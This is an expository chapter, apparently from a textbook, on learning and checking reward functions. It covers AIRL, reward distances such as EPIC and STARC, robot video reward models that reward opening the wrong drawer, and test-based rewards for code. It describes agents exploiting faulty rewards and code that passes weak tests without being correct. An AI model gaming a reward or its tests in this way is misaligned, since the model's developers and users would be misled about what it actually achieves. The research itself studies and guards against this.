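To learn from comparisons, the designer shows a person two short clips of behaviour and asks which is better. She then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing the first clip is

P = e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the person chooses the first clip about 73% of the time. A program adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Only the difference between the totals affects P, so adding the same constant to every step makes no difference when the clips are equally long. The choices also contain no information about situations that appear in none of the clips.

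Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations instead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called AIRL, in which two models train in turns. A policy produces runs, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. Its estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert is

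D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the function to be learned. The policy gets a higher reward for steps with a high D, so it comes to resemble the expert. When the two match, D is ½ everywhere, and f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the expert's own probability of taking that action.

Suppose the expert turns right at a junction nine times out of ten. Then f is log 0.9, or about −0.1, for a right turn and log 0.1, or about −2.3, for a left turn. Using f as the reward encourages a new agent to copy the expert's turns, regardless of where they lead.

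### When the food moves

In the T-shaped maze that Meehl's Martian studied, the food was always at the right end, so "turned right" and "reached the food" described the same runs. The Martian could remove the food and see what happened, but a program that learns from recorded runs can't. The shaping theorem implies that more runs of the same kind won't help the program distinguish the two.

Let the states be the junction, the end with food and the empty end. The rat walks back to the junction after each visit. The true reward r gives 1 point for a step that starts at the food and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the learned reward is

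r̂(s, a) = r(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. Let Φ be 1 at the food and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right at the junction | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Turn left at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from the food | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Return from the empty end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward gives 0.9 points for each right turn and nothing otherwise. In this maze, it is also a shaped version of "reached the food", so both rewards have the same best policy. A rat that always turns right gets a discounted return of about 4.74 under either reward.

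If we move the food to the left end, turning right leads to the empty end, so T has changed. The shaping term for a right turn should now be 0, but the learned reward still contains the old value of 0.9. An agent trained on it will keep turning right, collect its 4.74 points and never eat. Fu and colleagues use a similar example with three states, in which swapping the effects of two actions sends the agent to the worst state in every round.

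A shaping term that takes the actual next state as an input, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), would adjust to the new maze. The learned reward fails because it depends on the action and is correct only if that action leads to the same place as before.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' remedy was to split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the state, so it can't represent a preference for right turns. The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping and account for whatever else distinguishes the expert's choices. After training, the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h. Fu and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions g equals the true reward plus a constant, and the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

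The result assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. If the designer also cares about how much force a robot uses, g can't express that. The result also assumes that each action has one certain outcome, and that training reaches the ideal end point, where the policy matches the expert.

The remaining condition is that every state must be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step. In the maze, the two ends are linked because the junction leads to both, but the junction isn't linked to either end. A wrong reward can therefore fit the data, such as one that gives 2 points at the junction, −0.8 at the food and −1.8 at the empty end. This reward depends only on the state, and the rat's best policy under it is to visit the food as long as the rat has to keep walking. If the designer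 later lets the rat stand still, it will stay at the junction and collect 2 points per step. If the rat had been free to stand still during the demonstrations, its choice to go to the food would have ruled this reward out.

The state must also include whatever the reward depends on. If it records only whether the rat is at the left or right end, a state-only reward for being at the right end fits every run but fails when the food moves. Even if the state includes the food's position, the data don't determine the rewards for states with food on the left as long as the food stays on the right, because the rat never enters those states.

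Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, because the shaping theorem lets us add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which also depends on the next state, to a reward without changing the best policy in any environment. Their counterexample uses a reward that depends on the action, such as "turned right".

The state-only version recovered the true reward in randomly generated environments with 16 states, and it still produced the best policy after the transitions changed. The version whose reward could depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random. In another experiment, a reward was learned from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, and two of the robot's legs were then shrunk and disabled. A new agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130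 on average, compared with 315 for an agent trained on the true reward. The other methods tested scored between −43 and −59 and failed to move the robot forwards.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) later reported less favourable results in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They used another of Fu's tasks, in which an agent must find its way around a wall whose position changes after the reward is learned. They trained new agents from scratch on each learned reward and scored them on the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

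| Reward used in training | New agent, original maze | New agent, wall moved | Policy trained alongside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.2 | −6.6 | – |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.6 | −5.0 | – |
| AIRL, state only | −27.3 | −22.7 | −5.4 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 | −5.1 |

The state-only reward failed even in the original maze, so a change in dynamics can't be the whole explanation. The policy trained alongside it had done well, which suggests that the reward was reliable only for the steps that policy took. Fu and colleagues had already noticed that a reward learned this way can stop giving a useful signal to weaker policies from earlier in training. They tried to reduce the problem by also training the reward on steps from the previous 20 rounds.

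### Training a new agent on an old reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on such failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. One agent, the *sampler*, trained alongside the reward and supplied the clips. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new agent, the *relearner*, from a random start. Because they generated the preferences from a known reward, they could score both agents on it.

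In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, which had to run forwards. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, but the total training of the sampler, the policy trained alongside the reward model, varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, then used each one to train five relearners, which are new policies trained from scratch. Longer training improved the samplers, but the relearners trained on the resulting reward models performed worse.

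The suspected cause was the choice of clips. In an example with 8 million steps, most clips showed fast running, while the clips from a run with 1 million steps covered good and bad performance more evenly. A reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a new agent, which begins by flailing.

A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned points for staying in one room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data about the other room and sometimes predicted very high rewards in it. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the predictions of five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because errors in places without data partly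 cancel. If the five errors were independent, their average would typically be less than half as large as a single one.

The samplers scored about the same with one reward model as with five, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference. The tasks were simple, though, and in a smaller grid, training the samplers longer did not clearly harm the relearners. McKinney and colleagues warned that averaging and shorter sampler training might not help in larger systems.

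### Rewards that depend on incidental features

A relearner's poor performance shows that something is wrong, but not what the reward model responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to find this out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* by examining reward models directly. One of their environments was an 11-by-11 grid with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a model to predict this reward from images of an expert's runs, which should be much easier than learning from human judgements.

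Michaud and colleagues then made *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Computing the true reward requires finding the goal in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covers it in the image after the move. The learned model responded almost entirely to the image after the move. They guessed that it gave a reward of 0 if a goal was visible in that image and 1 if none was, since the agent hides the goal by covering it.

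Images edited by hand showed that the learned reward was wrong, without anyone having to train an agent. With the goal removed, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent hadn't reached anything. With a second goal added and the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it was strongly negative.

The faulty reward still worked in a new environment with goals in both corners. Its output was about 0 when the agent covered one goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal earned more than wandering. New agents trained on it performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues pointed out that the faulty reward would fail badly if an object in the grid could remove all the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

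They found something similar in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the model relied mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the model relied on the ball. Hiding the score made the Seaquest model's output much noisier and left the Breakout model's output unchanged. But the agents' results didn't follow this pattern:

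| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Share of true-reward result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |

A saliency map can therefore suggest what a reward depends on, but a large change in the reward's output doesn't imply a large change in behaviour. Such maps have since been used mostly on agents. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make a few maps for a single agent and interpret them by eye, and only two earlier studies had analysed them systematically.

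### Comparing rewards without training

Michaud and colleagues wanted a measure of difference that ignores harmless changes in a reward, such as multiplying every value by ten. They suggested starting from Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave's group had developed to compare a learned reward with the true one without training an agent.

A measure that compares the learned reward with the user's preferences can find faults that the trained agent's behavior doesn't reveal. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and appears correct. If someone later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

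The first step in EPIC is to remove any shaping by converting each reward R to a *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is the average over random states S and S′ and a random action A, drawn independently from distributions the designer chooses. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R also adds −Φ(s) to the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so the Φ(s) terms cancel, and the terms for s′ cancel in the same way.

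The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Because a correlation ignores scale, multiplying a reward by ten has no effect.

For the maze, let the three states be equally likely, and let the actions be "right" and "left", also equally likely, with both leading back to the junction from either end. "Turned right" gives an average of 0.45 at the junction and 0.15 over all states. Its canonical value for a right turn that reaches the food is therefore 0.9 + 0 − 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.315. For three transitions, the canonical values are:

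| Transition | "Reached the food" | "Turned right" |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, to the food | 0.6 | 0.315 |
| Left turn, to the empty end | −0.3 | −0.585 |
| Return from the food | −0.3 | 0.27 |

With equal weights, the correlation is 0.54 and the EPIC distance is 0.48. Both rewards have the same best policy in this maze, so training an agent here would not reveal the difference between them. EPIC detects it because the canonical form also averages over moves that the maze doesn't allow, such as a right turn to the empty end.

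Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage. An agent that follows the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

of the true return, where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the best policies use. This guarantee can be very weak. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state in the maze, K can be as high as 18. The bound then says nothing useful unless D is below about 0.003, because the rat can't lose more than the 4.74 points available.

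In practice, much larger distances still predicted the results of training in the maze with the moving wall. With random actions as the coverage distribution, the distance from the true reward was 0.07 for the reward learned from comparisons, 0.57 for state-only AIRL and 0.78 for the other version of AIRL. New agents trained on these rewards scored in the same order, with the highest score for the smallest distance.

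### Which transitions to compare

The conclusion can depend on the choice of coverage distribution. If we compare the two rewards on the corresponding transitions of the T-maze with the food on the left, their EPIC distance is about 1 instead of 0.48.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this dependence. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited place, where it gave more reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on a random policy's. By both measures it was closer to the true reward than any learned reward in the study, yet new agents trained on it scored about −30. A mixture of expert and random behaviour reached the place often enough to raise the distance to 0.40. A designer who doesn't know where the fault is can't be sure that her mixture will reach it.

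Covering every conceivable transition causes a different problem, because reward models give arbitrary outputs for impossible transitions that were not in their training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, gave the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, a kind of move that EPIC's canonical form includes. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose next states that are possible, or nearly so.

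On a simulated robot arm, agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 33, while agents trained on one learned from direct reward labels scored 82. When distances to the true reward were measured on data from random actions, EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one). DARD correctly placed the better reward closer (0.050, against 0.064 for the worse one). However, DARD can be unreliable when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the measured distance.

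In the maze with the food on the right, DARD gives the rewards "reached the food" and "turned right" the same transformed values of 0.45 for a right turn, −0.45 for a left turn and 0 for a return. The distance between them is therefore 0. With the food on the left, the values for "reached the food" swap signs and those for "turned right" don't, so the distance is 1. Each distance is correct for its own maze, but a designer who has only a model of the old maze gets the 0 and can't tell from it what will happen when the food moves. Wulfe and colleagues therefore recommend DARD where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

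Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also take the environment's dynamics into account, and they remove a further harmless difference. Suppose a lever releases food half the time. One reward gives 1 point when food appears and 0 when it doesn't, while another gives 0.5 for every press. The average for pressing is the same, so every policy has the same expected return under both. EPIC and DARD don't remove this difference. STARC does, for example by replacing each reward with

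E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where E averages over the next states S′ that the action can lead to, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy. It then divides by the overall size of the result and measures the distance. In the T-maze, this gives the same verdicts as DARD.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the distance is small, no way of optimising the learned reward can do much harm, and if it is large, at least one way can do a lot. Under their definition of loss, EPIC guarantees neither bound. This may help explain why, in McKinney's smaller grid, the EPIC distance rose with longer training but the relearners did not get worse. The STARC guarantees hold for one set of dynamics, so the designer has to recalculate the distance for each new environment.

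Calculating these distances exactly can also be impractical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the exact canonical form for EPIC requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers have to estimate it from samples.

The greater difficulty is that all three methods need two given rewards to compare, but designers usually learn a reward because they can't write down the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distances and putting more trust in large groups, since several reward-learning methods reached similar results. This works only if those learning methods make different mistakes. For example, several models trained on Seaquest with the score on the screen might all rely on it.

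### A driving test for robots

A person who knows what she wants might test the robot instead of its reward function. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short test, like a driving test, that any robot could take. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if its policy does as well as the best policy under the human's reward function, starting from any state.

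Suppose the robot's reward at either end of the maze is w₁ if the food is there, plus w₂ if that end is on the right. With the food on the right, the robot turns right if w₁ + w₂ > 0. With the food on the left, it turns left if w₁ > w₂. A robot that does both must have w₁ > |w₂|, so the food affects its reward more than the side does. A robot rewarded for "turned right" has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so it turns right in both cases and fails the test with the food on the left.

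This test works because we know that only two features matter. Brown and colleagues proved a more general result for a tester who can build her own environments. By observing the robot's policy in two of them, she can verify its alignment in an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward. Each observation covers a whole policy, so she may still have to check a decision in every state.

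The gambles in the continuity axiom suggest why two environments could be enough. Suppose the tester gives the food a value of 1, the junction 0.3 and the empty end 0. In the first environment, the robot can stay at the junction forever or take a gamble that gives it a 31% chance of staying at the food forever and otherwise leaves it at the empty end forever. In the second, the chance of food is 29%. A robot with the tester's values accepts the first gamble and refuses the second. If a robot that prefers the food to the empty end makes the same two choices, the value it gives the junction must lie between 29% and 31% of the way from the value it gives the empty end to the value it gives the food.

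If there is a similar pair of gambles for every state, the two environments determine the robot's whole reward within a narrow margin, except for its scale and an added constant. The scale and constant don't affect the best policy under any dynamics. However, a robot that is indifferent to everything could still pass the test by luck.

The step from two environments to all the others assumes that the robot is perfectly rational, meaning that everything it does is optimal under some reward. Real policies often aren't perfectly rational. In Fu's experiment with the four-legged robot, a policy that imitated the expert ran almost as well as possible on four working legs, but failed to move forwards after two were disabled. A perfectly rational agent with a reward for moving forwards would have found another way to move. The tester therefore needs independent evidence that the robot is rational,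 and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't provide it.

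## Checking robot rewards before training

Testing a trained robot can reveal a bad reward only after the money for training has been spent. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for one kind of fault before training, using a few hundred runs of the policy that training will start from. In this fault, a reward based on camera images is high even though the robot performed the requested action on the wrong object, such as opening the wrong drawer.

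### Scores from video

A simulator records how far every drawer is open, but a robot in a kitchen may have only cameras. Researchers therefore train models to score video frames against a written instruction. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. For a successful recording, the target score rises evenly from the first frame to 1 at the last. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to label, so for failures the model learns only which of two recordings does the task better. Some pairs combine recordings of different tasks, and the recording that doesn't match the instruction gets a target score of 0.

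Liang and colleagues included these pairs so that a robot would get no reward for doing the wrong task well. They reported that a rival model, RoboReward, often gave its highest score when a robot picked up the wrong object. On one task with a physical robot, training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate from 20% to 85%. Training on RoboReward's scores raised it to 55%.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboReward* that reward models that scored recorded attempts more accurately also gave better results in training. They concluded that progress on their accuracy benchmark is a meaningful proxy for usefulness. But the experiments in *CRITICHACK* show that a reward model can score well on accuracy and raise a robot's success rate while teaching it a bad habit.

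### The wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. A *wrong-object failure* is a run in which the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task. Luo and colleagues took a policy learned from demonstrations and trained copies of it on different rewards. As a control, they used the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer was open, which they call completion. They then ran some of the policies on a physical arm without further training.

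| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot (of 120) | Wrong drawer, robot (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 13 | 10 |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 21 | 29 |
| RoboReward | 23% | 26% | – | – |
| Completion | 31% | 16% | 24 | 12 |

The success rate alone would not have revealed that Robometer produced more wrong-object failures than completion did. The difference was 9.2 percentage points in simulation (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0) and 14.2 points on the physical robot, where the interval was much wider (4.2 to 25.0).

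Robometer also looks accurate overall, but it does little better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's runs, the success has the higher score 85% of the time. Of the 424 failures, 352 were runs in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and successes outscored those 91% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, which successes outscored only 54% of the time. The overall figure is high because the first group makes up 83% of the failures (0.83 × 91% + 0.17 × 54% = 85%).

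Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with other instructions to find out what the scores depend on. With "pick up the cup", the averages fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. With "open the top drawer", recordings of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and recordings of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. Pairing recordings of different tasks had not prevented this, and Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene.

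### Which outcomes become more frequent

Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of a run τ under the starting policy and π(τ) its probability after training. The usual penalty is β times the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)), so training maximises the average of

r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

where r(τ) is the reward for the run. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one run to another can't improve the total. This expression must therefore have the same value for every run, which means that

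π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each run's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. A large β means weak optimisation, because the penalty keeps the policy close to where it started.

Now let A be a kind of run, such as wrong-object failures, with a starting share P(A). Its new share is P(A) times the average of exp(r/β) within A, divided by the average over all runs. When β is large, exp(r/β) is nearly 1 + r/β, and the new share is approximately

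P(A) + P(A)(E[r | A] − E[r]) / β

Here E[r | A] is the mean reward of runs in A, and E[r] is the mean reward of all runs. The share therefore changes at the rate P(A)(E[r | A] − E[r]) per unit of 1/β. If 10% of runs are wrong-object failures with a mean reward of 0.8, and the overall mean is 0.5, the initial rate is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. At 1/β = 0.1, their share rises from 10% to about 10.3%.

This formula doesn't compare wrong-object failures with successes. Both can become more common as fewer runs achieve nothing, even if the reward ranks successes higher. In the starting policy's drawer runs, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the overall mean was 0.32. Luo and colleagues also followed individual test cases on a second drawer layout. Over five training runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

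The sign of the formula is a reliable guide only under weak optimisation, because the overall mean rises as training proceeds. Suppose that successes make up 30% of runs and score 0.9, wrong-object failures make up 10% and score 0.8, and the remaining 60% score 0.25. The overall mean is again 0.5, and the exact shares are:

| 1/β | Wrong object | Success | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
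| 1 | 13% | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| 20 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Wrong-object failures increase until the overall mean passes 0.8, and then successes replace them. If we swap the two high scores, success still rises at first, to 58% at 1/β = 4, but falls to 29% by 1/β = 20, while wrong-object failures reach 71%. A restricted version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed random inputs to a frozen policy, gave a similar result. In one strongly optimised run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

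Real training can also differ from the formula by producing behaviour that the starting policy never showed, whereas reweighting only changes how common existing runs are. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 starting runs until the mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, and the average rise over eight training runs was 10.2 points. For completion, it predicted a 2.5-point fall, but the measured change was a 1.9-point rise, which is within the margin of error. The predictions were better in the restricted version, where new behaviour is less of a problem. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

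### When two cubes compete

The overall mean is the right comparison only if a wrong-object run can replace any other run. In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside the target cube. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position. If training makes it favour one position, it will stack the cube there more often and the other cube less often. Decoy stacks therefore replace target stacks, so the check has to compare the mean reward for decoy stacks with the mean reward for target stacks.

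Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever of the two red cubes the robot had used. When the decoy stood there, its stacks averaged 0.67 and the target's 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted more wrong stacks. When they swapped the cubes, the decoy's stacks averaged 0.52 and the target's 0.73, so they predicted no increase. Comparing the decoy's score with the overall mean in that arrangement, 0.34, would have given a false alarm.

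In a third arrangement, the target came first again, but the policy trained with a near-red decoy in some runs and a blue one in others. With the near-red decoy, the wrong cube still scored higher. But the policy chooses one position for both decoys, and the target's position scored higher when the scores for both were pooled. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would not increase with either colour, and training eliminated them.

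The same reward was safe in two arrangements and harmful in another, so passing the check in one arrangement is weak evidence that the reward will be safe in the next. The designer also has to know how the policy makes its choices before she can say which runs compete. If she could decide which runs compete after seeing the result, she could explain away any failed prediction. For stacking, Luo and colleagues fixed the predictions and the tests before training.

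### Nine predictions

To run the check, the designer collects runs of the starting policy, labels each outcome, scores every run with the proposed reward, and compares the mean scores for the two outcomes. Luo and colleagues compared the check's prediction with the training result in nine studies. The "Robometer recipe" in the table is the published procedure for training with Robometer. It adds up progress scores and ends a run once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6.

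| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Compared with | Prediction | Wrong-object share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | increase* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | increase* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
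| Cubes, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Cubes, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, two decoy colours | about 0.45 | 0.67 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

(An asterisk marks a prediction made after training.)

Luo and colleagues count a prediction of an increase as correct if the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than a true measure of the task did. All nine predictions met this standard. The rise from 14% to 16% with the repaired reward counts as no increase because training on completion produced the same change. The studies cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy, so nine out of nine is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the training results could have visibly contradicted seven of the predictions, and the two arrangements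 with the near-red decoy differ only in the positions of the cubes.

The check needed 120 to 512 trials, while a single training run took 5,040. A program can label the outcomes in simulation, and a person can label them from video for a physical robot. On the 120 robot trials of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

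Like the sanity checks for driving rewards, this check requires no training, but it uses runs that the policy produces instead of a few that the designer invents. It covers only the failures the designer has thought to label. A failure absent from the starting runs has no mean score to compare, although the policy may still learn it during training.

### Putting the other drawer back

Weaker optimisation would only slow the increase in wrong-object failures, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward. After each simulated run, a program revisits the moments in the eight frames that Robometer scores. It puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, renders the frames again, and gives them to Robometer with the same instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show it beside a cabinet where nothing has moved.

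On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on the repaired reward succeeded in 31% of simulated runs and opened the wrong drawer in 16%, the same as with completion. On the physical robot, they opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for policies trained on the original reward. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained.

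Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement comes from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut the robot's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also removes evidence of side effects. If a robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the program would stand the vase up again before Robometer scored the pictures. Protecting the vase would require a separate reward term.

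### Stating the task as tests

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026), Yu, Wu and Ke argue that rewards are hard to design because one number has to both define the goal and guide a learner that is still far from it. They use separate tests for these jobs, much as programmers write test suites for code. *Pass-fail tests* define the goal, and *indicative tests* measure progress.

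One task is to make a simulated two-legged robot run. The robot passes if its torso stays upright and at least 1.2 units high at every step, and its average speed is at least 8. The indicative tests count the steps at which the torso was upright and the steps at which it was high enough, and they measure the robot's average speed. The designer sets a threshold for each quality but does not weight them against each other.

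The program turns the tests into a reward by comparing pairs of runs. Two runs that pass every test are tied. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins, and if the numbers are equal, the program compares the runs on the tests that past runs have failed most often. If both runs pass the same tests, it compares their indicative results, starting with the measure that has improved least. A model then learns a total score for each run from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and a second model divides the total into rewards for single steps. The policy trains on those rewards while the program collects new runs and updates both models.

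Yu and colleagues proved that this kind of training can't move the policy further from the goal if runs closer to passing every test never get a lower total than runs further away. Their proof uses the same multiplication by an exponential of the reward that explains the wrong-drawer result. Runs nearer the goal get the larger factors, so the average distance can't increase. But the program has no access to these distances, and its comparison rule is only a guess at them. A robot that stands still and upright passes two of the three tests. A robot that runs at a speed of 7.9 and stoops for a single step passes only one test, so it loses the comparison even though it is much closer to running properly.

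With the same learning algorithm, the tests gave a better balance than the simulator's hand-written reward:

| Running on two legs | Target | Hand-written reward | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness (1 is vertical) | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 |

The policy trained on the hand-written reward ran too low, even though that reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness. Neither policy reached the target speed in this or two other running tasks. Training on tests therefore gave a better compromise but did not achieve the stated goal. It was also slower at first and produced less steady movement. With PPO, another common learning algorithm, it matched the hand-written reward on some tasks and did much worse on others.

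The designer still faces trade-offs when the robot can't meet every threshold. With a target speed of 8, raising the required uprightness from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced the average speed from 7.34 to 5.55. The policy also trains on a learned reward, which may be wrong about runs unlike those compared to train it. However, the designer can use the pass-fail tests separately to check whether more runs pass as the reward rises.

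For the cabinet, she could add a test that no other drawer opens by more than 20 mm. This test would also catch runs in which the robot opens both drawers, which Luo and colleagues count as successes. But it requires measuring how far each drawer has moved, and designers use image-based rewards when they don't have that measurement.

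## Automatic checks as rewards for code and mathematics

Programmers routinely write tests for their software, so developers training a language model to write code can use the test results as the reward. For mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with an answer key. Researchers call such scores *verifiable rewards* because a program, rather than a person or a second model, decides whether an answer passes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which gives 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

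The checking program verifies only that the code passes the tests, and incorrect code can pass them. Suppose the task is to write a function that doubles a number, and the only test is that 2 gives 4. A function that squares its input passes, and so does one that always returns 4. A second test, that 3 gives 6, rules out both of these but not a function that fails on negative numbers. The check can also reject a correct function because the function has an unexpected name. In mathematics, a check of the final answer can accept a faulty derivation that ends in the right number.

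A common way to train on such scores is an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program gives each one a reward r. Each answer's *advantage* is then

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

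Even with automatic checks, a rising reward doesn't guarantee a better model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Tests that reject correct code

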